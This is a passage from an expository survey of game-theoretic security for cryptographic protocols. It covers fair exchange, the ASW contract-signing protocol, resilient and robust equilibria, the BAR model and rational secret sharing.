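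Splitting isn't always necessary, though. Melissen describes a protocol in which Alice and Bob each send the TTP a signature together with a 0 or a 1, and the TTP forwards the signatures only if the numbers match. Suppose both always sign, and each gets 2 from the exchange and 1 otherwise. Both sending 0, both sending 1, and both tossing a coin are all equilibria. Tossing coins gives each of them only 1.5 on average, so it is not optimal, and in the other two equilibria the exchange always happens. The same holds for any payoffs with which both support the exchange. The gap in the theorem's proof is that its randomized equilibrium can be worse for everybody than one without randomizing.

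This verdict is favorable, but the protocol could easily fail in practice. Two strangers have no way to agree on 0 or 1, and if each guesses, the exchange fails half the time. Melissen uses the example to show that a protocol can have a successful run that its participants cannot reliably find.

### The ASW contract-signing protocol

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed the best-known protocol to which this theory has been applied, usually called ASW. It is optimistic, meaning that the TTP steps in only if something goes wrong. Their companion paper, *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, explains that earlier optimistic protocols used deadlines, which left one party waiting if they were long and exposed the other to being cheated if they were short. In the new designs, either party can get a final answer from the TTP at any time.

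As Shmatikov and Mitchell describe it in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol*, the exchange has four messages:

1. Alice signs and sends a commitment, which contains the text of the contract, the name of the TTP and a hash of a secret random number. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the number.
2. Bob signs and sends his own commitment, which contains Alice's message and a hash of his own secret number.
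3. Alice sends her secret number.
4. Bob sends his.

The two commitments and the two numbers together form a valid contract. If someone stops halfway, the TTP accepts two kinds of request. Alice can ask it to abort if Bob has not replied to her commitment. Anyone who holds both commitments can ask it to resolve, and the TTP then signs the pair, creating a replacement contract as binding as the normal one.

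The TTP acts on whichever request reaches it first and gives the same answer to every later request. If Alice's request to abort arrives first, the TTP will give her and Bob only a statement that the exchange was aborted. If Bob's request to resolve arrives first, the TTP will answer Alice's request to abort with the replacement contract.

Once Alice has sent her commitment, she can no longer be sure of avoiding the contract. Bob can write his own commitment and take both to the TTP without replying to her. If he gets there before her request to abort, she is bound even though she never heard from him. Bob has no option to abort, but he can avoid the contract by ignoring her first message.

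Shmatikov and Mitchell also found that the original design let a dishonest party hold a valid contract while the honest party could get only a replacement that was inconsistent with it. A small change to one message prevents this.

### Who can defend ASW

Jamroga and colleagues conclude that, if the TTP is reliable, Alice can defend on her own the objective that Bob never gets a contract without her getting one, and Bob can defend on his own the objective that Alice never gets one without him. Each needs only their own wish for fair treatment, under both Nash equilibrium and undominated strategies.

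They then let the TTP stop at any time, and give the security level for fairness as {{Bob}, {TTP}} under both concepts. They reason that Bob can send his signed contract as soon as he has Alice's, while Alice can't achieve fairness without an honest TTP.

In the naive protocol, Alice was enough under Nash equilibrium because she could refuse to sign. In ASW she can instead refuse to send her commitment. Suppose only Alice supports fairness. In any unfair run, she would have done better to send nothing, since that leads to no contract, which is fair. So no unfair run is an equilibrium. An equilibrium also always exists, in which Alice sends nothing and neither Bob nor the TTP would respond if she did. Neither of them can produce a contract without her commitment, and she gains nothing by sending it. Alice therefore belongs in the security level under Nash equilibrium, provided that she decides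 before she sends the commitment. Under undominated strategies she does not, because she may send it in the hope that all goes well.

Whether the TTP belongs in the level depends on what counts as unfair. Suppose Bob receives Alice's secret number and keeps his own. Alice could get a replacement contract from the TTP, but if she doesn't care, she may not ask. Even a TTP that wants fairness cannot help her then, so this run is an equilibrium. If fairness means that both parties or neither end up with a contract, the run is unfair, and the level under Nash equilibrium is {{Alice}, {Bob}}, the same as for the naive protocol. Melissen argues that such a run should not count against a protocol if the victim gave up fairness voluntarily. On that view, the TTP alone is enough.

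Bob's support is enough under Nash equilibrium, because he can ignore Alice's commitment. The published argument for relying on him covers only the case in which Alice sends her secret number directly. If Bob sends his commitment, she can instead take it to the TTP and get a replacement contract. If the TTP then ignores Bob, he gets nothing. Under undominated strategies, Bob may take this risk if he wants the contract and can't tell a slow TTP from a dishonest one, so his support would not be enough.

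### Asking the TTP to toss a coin

A fair protocol can still give one party an advantage during the exchange. A protocol is balanced if no party can ever decide alone whether the contract goes through. ASW is balanced only if neither party can delay the other's messages to the TTP, because a party who can delay them can ensure that their own request arrives first. Chadha and colleagues proved in 2005 that every fair, optimistic protocol in which nobody has to wait indefinitely lets one of the parties decide the outcome alone at some point.

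Melissen discusses a variant by Aizatulin that adds a round of pre-commitments before the commitments. If a party with only a pre-commitment asks the TTP to resolve, the TTP may accept or refuse. If the TTP always sides with Bob, Alice cannot control the result, but Bob can. If it accepts half of these requests at random, neither party can be sure of getting a contract or of preventing one.

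## Coalitions, faulty participants and participants who harm others

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no participant can gain by deviating alone. But Alice might bribe the trusted third party (TTP), or Bob's computer might crash halfway through the protocol. Participants can also harm others without losing anything themselves, as Alice can by withholding the key in Syverson's protocol. Protecting against these threats usually requires adding participants or making stronger assumptions about the participants.

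### Coalitions

A coalition is a group of participants who choose their strategies together. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, call a strategy profile σ a k-resilient equilibrium if no coalition of up to k participants can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members. In symbols, for every coalition C of at most k participants, every joint strategy τ_C and every member i,

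u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ u_i(σ),

where σ_−C means that everyone outside C keeps to σ. A 1-resilient equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

A review by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011) gives an example of a Nash equilibrium from which a coalition can gain by deviating. Several people each choose 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a person who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. It is not 2-resilient, because two people who switch together get 2 each. In the wormhole attack on Lightning payments, two users on a payment's route similarly cooperate to take a third user's fee.

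Whether a coalition gains can be a matter of definition. Suppose Alice and Carol get 2 each by following the protocol, and a joint deviation would change their payoffs as follows:

| Alice, Carol | Both gain | One gains, neither loses | Their total rises | At least one gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3, 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5, 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3, 0 | no | no | no | yes |

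The 2011 review counts only deviations from which every member gains. The 2006 definition uses the last column, so it is the hardest to satisfy. Katz explains in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography* when the last two columns make sense. The total matters if members can pay each other, since Alice could turn 5 and 1 into 3 each by giving Carol 2. A gain for one member is enough if that member controls the others, for example by hacking their computers.

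Resilient equilibria don't always exist. For example, no outcome is 2-resilient when three people divide 3 euros by majority vote. Under any division, the two people with the smallest shares have at most 2 euros in total, so they can both gain by voting to split all 3 between themselves.

In all these definitions, outsiders keep following the protocol while the coalition deviates. *Cooperative concurrent games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) instead studies the core, where a deviation counts only if the coalition gains whatever the outsiders then do. In the deposit game, the buyer might burn the deposit if the seller withholds the goods, so the seller can't be sure of gaining, and the buyer's empty threat deters the seller again. The paper also considers a version that counts only responses that leave the outsiders no worse off than before. This rules out burning the deposit, which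 would leave the buyer with −5 instead of 2.

### Faulty participants

Resilience assumes that people deviate only for gain. But some deviate because their computers are broken, because they misunderstand the software or because they want something the designer did not expect. Abraham and colleagues mention the file-sharing network Gnutella, where sharing files burdened users and brought them no benefit. Almost 70% of users shared no files, but the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses.

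An equilibrium is t-immune if no t participants can make anyone else worse off. Suppose the members of a bargaining group each get 2 if everyone stays. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and those who stay after somebody has left get nothing. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no coalition can gain by leaving, since 2 is the highest possible payoff. But if one person goes home, everyone who stays loses 2, so the equilibrium is not 1-immune.

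Immunity is too strong a requirement for an exchange between two people. If Bob goes silent, Alice loses the 1 she would have gained, even if a TTP keeps her signature safe. Immunity makes more sense for a service with many participants, which can continue without a few of them.

An equilibrium is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and remains k-resilient whatever any t other participants do. Abraham and colleagues' 2006 formula includes only the second condition, but they treat immunity as a special case of robustness, so they evidently meant both.

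The second condition is hard to meet if sending messages lowers a participant's payoff at all. Suppose reaching a group's goal is worth 10 to each member, sending a message lowers the sender's payoff by 0.01, and the protocol still works if one member fails. Alice's first message goes to Bob. If Bob's computer is dead, Alice would have been 0.01 better off not sending it, and nothing else would have changed. So following the protocol is not her best response to every possible behavior of one faulty member, and the protocol is not (1,1)-robust. The argument works for any number of participants. Robustness requires Alice not to regret following the protocol even after she learns who was faulty.

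### Replacing a mediator with messages

A mediator is a trusted party who collects private messages and gives each player advice. Suppose Alice and Bob approach a narrow bridge from opposite sides, and each can wait or go. If both wait, each gets 2. If one goes, that person gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both go, each gets 0. A mediator can choose with equal probability among the three outcomes in which they don't both go, and privately tell each person what to do. Neither gains by ignoring the advice if the other follows it, and each gets 2 on average. If each tossed a coin instead, each would get 1.5 on average.

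*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) works out how many players are needed to replace a mediator with messages among the players while keeping the equilibrium (k,t)-robust. In the table, ε means that a player may still gain a small amount ε by deviating.

| Number of players | What else is needed | Minimum for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
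| more than 3k + 3t | private channels between players | 10 |
| more than 2k + 3t | private channels, known payoffs and a punishment | 8 |
| more than 2k + 2t | a way to broadcast to everybody; ε | 7 |
| more than k + 3t | cryptography; ε | 6 |
| more than k + t | cryptography and a trusted list of everyone's public keys; ε | 4 |

Each threshold is the best possible under its assumptions, because in some games with fewer players no replacement works. Other games may need fewer players than the threshold requires.

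The first two thresholds come from secret sharing. The players do the mediator's calculation on data split into shares, so that any m shares determine the result. The k + t possible deviators must not be able to reconstruct the result alone, so m is at least k + t + 1. The others must be able to recover it even if k + t of the shares are false, and correcting each false share takes two extra shares. This method therefore needs at least (k + t + 1) + 2(k + t) = 3k + 3t + 1 players.

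A punishment is a way of playing, such as refusing to continue, that leaves every coalition member worse off than the equilibrium would. With a punishment, the players only have to detect the coalition's false shares, which takes one extra share per false share instead of two. The total falls to 2k + 3t + 1. The players still have to correct the shares of the t faulty players, who may not care about being punished.

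Such a protocol cannot have a fixed last round, because the threat to stop deters no one once nothing remains to be done. Abraham and colleagues proved that, even with a punishment, no protocol with a fixed limit on its length can replace every mediator for three players. This contradicted an earlier protocol by Ben-Porath that took a limited number of rounds.

The results apply to games in which players talk first and then each make one move simultaneously, and in which the messages have no value in themselves. They therefore don't remove the need for a TTP in contract signing, where Bob benefits as soon as Alice's signature arrives. They also assume that messages arrive on time. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) found in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* that without this assumption, the results depend on what happens if the talking never ends and on whether the players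 control that outcome.

Even where players can replace a mediator, they may have to trust someone else instead. With the smallest number of players, they have to trust whoever compiled the list of public keys.

### The BAR model

Aiyer and colleagues applied the BAR model to a backup service for dormitories and similar groups. The service tolerates up to f Byzantine participants, who may do anything, even if all the others are rational rather than altruistic.

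Aiyer and colleagues avoid the problem of regret by assuming that rational participants are cautious. Each expects f Byzantine participants to act in whatever way hurts it most. Suppose Alice's computer saves bandwidth by not sending Bob's computer a message it expects. Bob's computer then ignores hers until the message arrives. If the f Byzantine computers ignore hers as well, she may not get enough replies to have her own requests carried out. Access to her backups is worth far more to her than the bandwidth, so she sends every message. A message is wasted if Bob's computer is dead, but she can't know that when she sends it.

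The service needs at least 3f + 2 participants, one more than comparable systems that treat all non-Byzantine participants as honest. The participants take turns proposing a request. If Alice is slow, the others want to end her turn, but she wants them to wait and accept her request. The protocol therefore excludes her from the steps that end her turn, and the extra participant makes up for her absence.

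Other mechanisms create evidence of misbehavior. A computer that stores someone's file signs a receipt. If it later returns the wrong data, the receipt serves as proof against it, and the others expel it. A failure to answer is harder to prove, because Bob can always say that Alice's request never arrived. So if he does not answer her directly, she sends her request through the group's shared log, where everyone can see whether he responds.

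The guarantees apply to every participant who isn't Byzantine:

- They can retrieve their data within the storage period, which is 30 days and renewable.
- Nobody can produce evidence of misbehavior against a participant who follows the protocol.
- Anyone who stores more than their quota risks being caught.
- Someone whose disk fails gets a limited time to rejoin and recover their data, though only a few times.

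In a group of ten with f = 2, each participant has to provide about 1.3 GB of space to back up 1 GB.

A trusted authority has to control who joins, since otherwise one person could join under many names. Rational participants must also not collude. Aiyer and colleagues count any who do as Byzantine, so in a group of 30 coworkers, the guarantees hold only if at most nine members are faulty or colluding.

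According to the 2011 review, following the protocol may be far from the best response if the Byzantine participants behave differently from what cautious participants expect. For example, if Alice becomes sure that nobody in her dormitory is malicious, she has less reason to send every message. The review also notes practical drawbacks of services like this one, such as fixed membership and sending useless data so that everyone uses the same bandwidth. A later system for streaming live video avoided some of these problems by letting participants gain up to 10% from deviating.

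### Harm without gain

In Syverson's protocol, Alice does equally well whether she sends the key or keeps it. This does not violate Nash equilibrium or k-resilience, because neither she nor any partner gains by keeping the key. But keeping it harms Bob, who has already paid. Brice and colleagues therefore assume that participants are malicious but not self-sacrificing, meaning that they harm others whenever they can do so without harming themselves.

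A coalition has a harmful deviation if its members can change their strategies so that some outsider gets less than before and no member does. A strategy profile is a strong secure equilibrium if no coalition has a harmful deviation. Syverson's protocol is not a strong secure equilibrium because the tie lets a coalition harm an outsider without any member getting less.

The definition is weaker than immunity in one way and weaker than resilience in another:

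- When somebody leaves the bargaining group, the others lose, but so does the person who leaves. Everyone staying is therefore a strong secure equilibrium, though it isn't 1-immune.
- If the game of choosing 0 or 1 has only two players, everyone choosing 0 is a strong secure equilibrium. The two can gain by switching together, but there is no outsider to harm.

Brice and colleagues apply the idea to protocols by replacing payoffs with a simpler description. Each participant has a wronging condition, the set of outcomes they would not accept even to help somebody else cheat. For example, Alice might count as wronged if she gives up her item and gets nothing back. A protocol is again a set of strategy profiles.

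An attack by an alliance is an outcome in which everyone outside the alliance follows the protocol and at least one outsider is wronged, but no member of the alliance is. A protocol is safe if there is no attack on it. The protocol should also reach its goal whenever everyone follows it.

A theorem links safety to strong secure equilibrium when each participant's payoff is 0 if they are wronged and 1 otherwise. With these payoffs, a protocol is safe if and only if every profile it allows is a strong secure equilibrium in which everyone gets 1.

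To see why, suppose the protocol is safe. The definition of an attack also covers an alliance with no members, so nobody is wronged when everyone follows the protocol, and everyone gets 1. A harmful deviation would then keep every coalition member at 1 and reduce some outsider to 0, which is an attack, contradicting safety. The converse follows by the same reasoning. Since nobody can get more than 1, these profiles are also Nash equilibria, which strong secure equilibria need not be in general.

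### An exchange without a trusted third party

Alice and Bob can't exchange items safely in this sense by themselves, because whoever receives an item first can keep it. Brice and colleagues show how a third trader can help, even one nobody trusts.

Alice, Bob and Charlie each have an endless supply of items to send to the other two. They take turns as the intermediary, so when Alice and Bob trade, Charlie passes on their items. If someone cheats, the other two stop trading with the cheater. A trader counts as wronged if somebody cheats them, or if their trade stops although they haven't cheated anyone.

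Alice cannot cheat Bob alone, because Charlie handles the exchange. If Charlie helps her cheat, Bob stops trading with both of them. Alice is satisfied because she has the stolen item, but Charlie has stolen nothing and has lost her trade with Bob, so she counts as wronged and won't help.

This works even though the model assumes Alice is willing to give up all future trade for one stolen item. It relies on Charlie having more trade to lose. If Charlie knew that she was handling the last exchange, she could help Alice without losing anything.

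To be safe, Bob must also complete one exchange before starting the next. If he sent Alice's item through Charlie and Charlie's item through Alice at the same time, they could deliver the items to each other and give him nothing. The attack would succeed because both would have cheated Bob, so neither would count as wronged.

### Trusted and hostile parties

Wronging conditions can also express how far a participant can be trusted. Brice and colleagues model a trusted third party as wronged whenever Alice or Bob is, so it never joins an alliance against either of them, because it would also be wronging itself. A participant with an empty wronging condition can never be wronged, so it will join any attack.

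The communication network's wronging condition is empty, because no participant can rely on the network to act in their favour. The network may delay messages for as long as doing so helps a cheating participant. It must eventually deliver every message, but Brice and colleagues make this a separate rule because it describes what the network cannot do, rather than what it would refuse to do.

The analyst models an outside attacker as an additional participant with an empty condition. Giving everyone except Alice an empty condition restores worst-case correctness, because a safe protocol then never wrongs Alice if she follows it, whatever the others do. A TTP that can be bribed also has an empty condition. The protocol that passes both signatures through the TTP then fails, because the TTP can give Bob's signature to Alice and withhold hers from Bob.

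Brice and colleagues also modeled the Zhou-Gollmann protocol, in which Alice sends Bob a message and each gets proof that the other took part. Alice is wronged if Bob gets his proof and she never gets hers. The definition of an attack covers every alliance, so analysts don't have to work out which parties might side with whom, as they did in an earlier check of the protocol. However, computing strong secure equilibria can be slow.

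### When the attacker's preferences are known

Knowing what the attackers want can greatly reduce the number of honest participants a protocol needs. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues study n generals deciding whether to attack or retreat. One attacker controls t of them, the traitors, and the rest always follow the protocol. In the consensus problem, the loyal generals must reach the same decision, and if they all start with the same preference, they must follow it. In the related broadcast problem, one general sends an order, and the loyal generals must all accept the same order, which must be the sender's if the sender is loyal.

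Suppose the attacker would most like the loyal generals to disagree, would next prefer them all to attack, and would least like them all to retreat. Assume that everyone hears the same announcements. Each general announces a vote, and they attack only if every vote is to attack. This protocol works even if all but one of the generals are traitors:

- If the loyal generals all want to attack, a traitor who votes to retreat causes the attacker's worst outcome, so the traitors vote to attack.
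- If the loyal generals all want to retreat, they retreat whatever the traitors do.
- If the loyal generals are divided, everyone hears both votes and retreats.

If the generals can only send private messages, a traitor could tell one general "attack" and another "retreat". For this case, Groce and colleagues use a protocol that either delivers the same votes to everyone or lets all loyal generals notice that something went wrong, and they then retreat.

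The table gives the number of traitors that the generals can tolerate without signatures or other advance preparation:

| What the designer knows about the attacker | Consensus | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | t < n/3 | t < n/3 |
| Disagreement is its favorite outcome | t < n/3 | t < n/3 |
| Disagreement is its least favorite outcome | t < n/2 | t < n |
| Its exact payoffs | t < n | t < n |

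Signatures would help against an unknown attacker, but consensus would still be impossible once half the generals were traitors.

Knowing only that the attacker likes disagreement best therefore doesn't help. If the attacker hates disagreement, broadcast is trivial. The sender tells everyone the order and they obey, because a traitorous sender doesn't want to give conflicting orders.

The designer's knowledge also has to be correct. If the attacker in the example actually prefers retreat, a single traitor can stop every attack by voting against it. A worst-case protocol for four generals would withstand that traitor.

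Groce and colleagues also found that protocols secure against a rational attacker may not be secure when combined. Normally, the generals can reach consensus by broadcasting their votes and following the majority, as long as fewer than half of them are traitors. Against a rational attacker, this can fail even if each broadcast is secure on its own, because the attacker may accept a bad result in one broadcast to get a better final decision.

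### Matching the definition to the threat

| Threat | Suitable definition | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Groups who cheat for profit | k-resilience | known payoffs, and possibly no equilibrium |
| A few faulty participants among many | t-immunity | enough participants to do without them |
| Both at once | (k,t)-robustness | more than 3k + 3t players without further help, and free messages |
| Selfish participants in a shared service | BAR model | at least 3f + 2 participants, controlled membership, no large coalitions |
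| Participants who harm others for free | safe protocol | knowing what each participant would refuse to accept |
| One attacker with known aims | rational Byzantine agreement | honest participants, and the right guess about the attacker |

The hardest threat to classify is someone who will lose money to do harm, such as a competitor of Bob's who pays to ruin his deal with Alice. If the competitor's payoffs include the benefit of Bob's failure, the deviation is profitable and resilience covers it. If the analyst doesn't know the competitor's motives, resilience gives no protection, and neither does a wronging condition under which the competitor won't accept a loss. The analyst then has to treat the competitor as faulty or give them an empty wronging condition, and the protocol will need more participants or a TTP that the competitor cannot buy.

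## Protocols that depend on secrets and cryptography

Some protocols share information rather than signatures or goods. Self-interest causes extra trouble here, because Alice may want to learn something and keep Bob from learning it. These protocols also rely heavily on cryptography, which the games for contract signing treat as unbreakable. Real cryptography always has a tiny chance of failing, so a participant who cares only about payoffs has a reason to attack it.

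### Why nobody sends their share

In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) studied self-interested people who hold shares of a secret. In Shamir's scheme, any m of the n shares determine the secret, and fewer reveal nothing. Suppose m is 2 and the secret is 7. The dealer picks a random line with value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and calculates modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, so Alice gets 10, Bob gets 2 and Carol gets 5.

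Any two of them can find the line and recover the secret, 7. Alice can't do it alone, because each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through her point. For larger m, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree m − 1, which any m points determine.

Halpern and Teague assume that everyone would rather learn the secret than not, and otherwise prefers that fewer others learn it. All participants choose at the same moment whether to send their share to the others. Suppose four people hold shares and any three shares are enough. Alice's choice then has these results:

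| How many others send | Alice sends | Alice stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | everyone learns | everyone learns |
| 2 | everyone learns | only Alice and the other silent person learn |
| 1 | only the two silent people learn | nobody learns |
| 0 | nobody learns | nobody learns |

Alice already knows her own share, so sending it never helps her. If one or two others send theirs, sending hers helps people she would rather keep from learning the secret. Staying silent therefore dominates sending.

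All four sending is still a Nash equilibrium, because one person's silence changes nothing when the other three send. Halpern and Teague considered this equilibrium unconvincing and set a stricter test. The analyst deletes every player's dominated strategies, then any strategies that are dominated in the smaller game that remains, and so on. A good protocol has to be a Nash equilibrium whose strategies survive all these deletions.

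### Why a known last round unravels the protocol

Repeating the exchange lets people punish silence by refusing to continue, but this threat fails if everyone knows when the protocol ends. Suppose it ends after round ten. As in the protocols that replace a mediator, the threat deters nobody in the last round, so nobody sends anything useful then. Silence in round nine therefore has no consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

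Halpern and Teague proved that any protocol with a known limit on its length fails their test if it lets anyone learn the secret. The formal proof is much harder than the idea, because deleting a strategy requires showing that a better one is still in the game and that some behavior by the others makes it better. Halpern and Teague therefore needed an almost complete list of which strategies are deleted and when.

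They proved the same for exchanging secrets fairly, and observed that every such protocol they could find, including the 1985 contract-signing protocol by Even and colleagues, had a known last round.

Halpern and Teague note, though, that the result fails if the test is subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the four-person example, everyone sending in a single round is subgame-perfect, because it is a Nash equilibrium and nothing happens afterwards.

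Katz reports that Kol and Naor objected to the test because it accepts some protocols that seem irrational to follow. The test also causes problems when messages are not exactly simultaneous, since two people who are supposed to speak in the same round will each wait for the other. Katz suggests requiring instead that following the protocol remain a best response when there is a small chance that others make mistakes. This rules out the equilibrium in which all four send, because Alice does better by staying silent if one of the others might fail to send.

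### Hiding the last round

The solution is to make the end of the protocol unpredictable. The simplest version comes from *Rational Secret Sharing Revisited*:

1. In each round, the dealer hands out new shares. With probability β they are shares of the real secret, and otherwise they are shares of a fake that everyone can recognize once they have put it together. Nobody can tell from their own share which it is.
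2. Everyone sends their share at the same moment.
3. If the result is the real secret, the protocol ends. If it is a fake, the next round begins. If anybody stayed silent, everyone else stops for good.

Suppose that every share is needed. Let U be Alice's payoff when everyone learns the secret, U⁺ her payoff when she alone learns it, and R her payoff when the protocol stops and she has to guess. If she follows the protocol, she eventually gets U. If she stays silent in some round, she gets U⁺ with probability β, because the round held the real secret. With probability 1 − β it held a fake, the others stop, and she gets R. Following the protocol is therefore at least as good as cheating if

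βU⁺ + (1 − β)R ≤ U.

Subtracting R from both sides gives β(U⁺ − R) ≤ U − R, and so

β ≤ (U − R)/(U⁺ − R).

With U⁺ = 4, U = 2 and R = 1, β can be at most 1/3, so the protocol takes at least three rounds on average, since the expected number of rounds is 1/β. At β = 1/3, Alice gets 2 on average whether she cheats or not, so a designer would choose a slightly smaller β. Waiting until a later round to cheat does not help her, because each round has the same chance of holding the real secret. If learning the secret alone were worth 100 to her, β could be at most 1/99 and the protocol would take at least 99 rounds on average.

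Halpern and Teague's own protocol uses coin tosses instead of fakes. Each of three players tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. By exchanging pieces of their results, they all learn whether the number of heads is odd, but not who has them. A player sends their share only if they have heads and the number is odd. With three heads, all three send and everyone learns the secret. With one head, only that player sends and nobody learns it. With two heads or none, nobody sends.

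A player who is supposed to send cannot tell whether the other two both have heads or both have tails. Staying silent would benefit the player if both have heads, but would end the protocol if both have tails. The probability that both have heads is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), which plays the role of β. With the same payoffs as before, α can be at most about 0.41. An attempt succeeds only if all three coins land heads, so the protocol needs about 14 attempts on average, each with several steps.

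Halpern and Teague also claimed that no protocol could work for two people. In their model, every share the dealer hands out belongs to the real secret, so anyone who receives the other person's share has learned it. *Rational Secret Sharing Revisited* refuted the claim with a protocol in which the dealer hands out shares of a fake secret in most rounds, so the other person's share is usually worthless. It also showed how the participants can do the dealer's work themselves, so the dealer does not have to stay for the whole protocol.

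A few honest participants can make this repetition unnecessary. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) gives a two-round protocol in which everyone learns the secret with high probability when a small minority is honest and many others are rational.

### No single protocol for all payoffs

The bound on β requires the designer to know how much people would gain by learning the secret alone, or at least an upper limit on that gain. Asharov and Lindell's *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing* points out that people may not know this even about themselves, and that those who do have no particular reason to report it honestly. The paper also proves that no protocol can work for every value of U⁺ when two people hold the two shares.

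Suppose such a protocol existed, and Alice had a trick that let her learn the secret without Bob one time in a thousand. With U = 2 and U⁺ = 4, she would not risk it. But the protocol must also work when U⁺ is 3,000. Trying the trick would then give her an average payoff of at least 3, as long as no outcome has a negative payoff, while following the protocol would give her only 2, so the protocol would not be an equilibrium. A protocol that works for every U⁺ must therefore leave no such trick with more than a negligible chance of success, which means it would have to be fair even against a malicious party who only wants to break it.

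Two people who take turns sending messages cannot reveal a secret with complete fairness. If they could, they could also toss a fair coin, by creating shares of a random bit and then revealing it. But Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two people who don't trust each other cannot toss a fair coin by taking turns.

When Alice and Bob can send messages simultaneously, Asharov and Lindell use a different argument. Whoever stops just before sending gets one more message than the other. Neither person should gain by stopping, so a single message can give only a small advantage. Asharov and Lindell show that Alice's chance of knowing the secret can exceed Bob's by at most 2β, where β is now the largest value that the formula allows for either person, with R replaced by the payoff when only the other person learns the secret. If the secret is long and random, both start with almost no chance of knowing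 it, and their chances can grow only in small steps, so the expected number of rounds must be greater than 1/(8√β).

Suppose U = 2, not learning the secret is worth 1, and learning it alone is worth U⁺ = 1,000,001. Then β is one in a million, and any protocol needs more than 125 rounds on average. The protocol with fakes needs a million, so a shorter protocol may exist. A protocol designed without knowing U⁺ has the same expected length whatever U⁺ is, so it fails when U⁺ is large enough.

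The result also depends on how strongly people want to be the only one who knows. Suppose at least three people take part, and Alice doesn't mind how many others learn the secret once one of them has. Asharov and Lindell's protocol for this case lets at least one person learn the secret first. Nobody else can then be the only one to know it, so staying silent can only keep them from learning it. The rest of the group can use β = 1/2 without knowing anyone's payoffs.

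### Taking turns, and lying

Messages are hard to deliver simultaneously over an ordinary network. Asharov and Lindell describe a protocol by Kol and Naor in which two people take turns instead. A dealer gives each person a list of possible secrets. The lists begin with the same fake entries, but one is longer, and its first extra entry is the real secret. Neither person knows whose list is longer. In each round, they reveal their next entries in a random order, except that the owner of the longer list goes first in the round with the real secret. The other person then has nothing left to reveal, and both learn from this silence that the last entry was real.

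Alice can abuse this by going silent early. Bob will then mistake a fake entry for the secret, while Alice knows it is fake because her list has not ended. Kol and Naor assume that she would not do this, because she does not learn the secret. Asharov and Lindell disagree, because Alice may gain more from Bob's acting on false information than from learning the secret herself. They add rounds in which the person who speaks second knows that the entry is fake. If Alice goes silent in one of these, Bob knows that she has cheated and accepts nothing. To decide how many such rounds to add, the designer has to know how much Alice would gain by misleading Bob. They proved that the designer needs this information for every protocol in which people take turns.

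People can also lie about what they know. Halpern and Teague consider participants who want to compute a result from private information, for example who is the richest, without revealing that information. Suppose Alice has a private bit 1, Bob has a private bit 0, and they want to know whether their bits differ. Alice reports 0 to a trusted third party (TTP), which announces that the bits are the same. Alice knows she lied, so she correctly concludes that the bits differ, while Bob believes the announcement.

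A TTP does not help here, so replacing it with cryptography can't help either. Halpern and Teague therefore consider only results for which honest reporting to a TTP is an equilibrium. They show that three or more people can compute these results without the TTP by hiding which round is last, as before.

### Why Nash equilibrium breaks down

Suppose Alice picks a random 128-bit number and sends Bob a commitment to it, which hides the number until she opens it. Bob then guesses the number, winning 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. If the commitment hid the number perfectly, Bob could do no better than guess at random.

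With a real cryptographic commitment, the player guessing Alice's number can also guess the random value she used to hide it, then test whether the two produce the message she sent. The test will almost certainly fail, but it very slightly improves his chances, and the game doesn't penalize him for trying. Guessing without testing is therefore not a best response, so it isn't part of a Nash equilibrium. Nearly every protocol that uses encryption or signatures has the same problem, because a participant can always try to guess a key.

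An ε-equilibrium, which tolerates gains of up to ε, only helps if the stakes are moderate. If the prize is 2¹²⁸ and one guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of winning it, the guess is worth 1 on average. Another option is to exclude attacks on cryptography from the game, but Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) object in *Pseudo-Equilibria* that it is unclear how to define such an attack formally, since any guess might be an attempt to break the cryptography.

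### Ignoring negligible gains

The most common answer is computational Nash equilibrium. In Katz's definition, the analyst considers a whole series of games, one for each value of a security parameter k, which usually stands for the length of the keys. The definition has two conditions:

- Every strategy is a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, such as k³.
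- No such program gains more than a negligible amount by deviating. An amount is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other fraction of this kind.

Trying every key takes about 2ᵏ steps, so the first condition rules it out. Trying k³ keys is possible, but it raises Bob's chances by only about k³/2ᵏ, which is negligible. Alice choosing at random and Bob guessing at random is therefore a computational Nash equilibrium.

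This definition applies only to long enough keys and does not specify a length. It also fails when the prize grows as fast as the chance of winning it shrinks. Psomas and colleagues describe a version of the guessing game in which Bob's prize doubles with every bit he guesses correctly, so guessing all k bits is worth 2ᵏ. Cryptographic proofs guarantee only that Bob's advantage is negligible. An advantage of 1/2^(k/2) is negligible, but it would still be worth 2^(k/2) to him on average.

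Computational Nash equilibrium also allows empty threats, such as the buyer's threat to burn the deposit. The usual remedy is subgame perfection, but Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010), explain why it does not work for cryptographic protocols. After any message from Alice, Bob could run a short, fast program that already contains the number hidden in that message. No program can be the best after every message, so no protocol that relies on Bob's failure to break a code would be subgame perfect.

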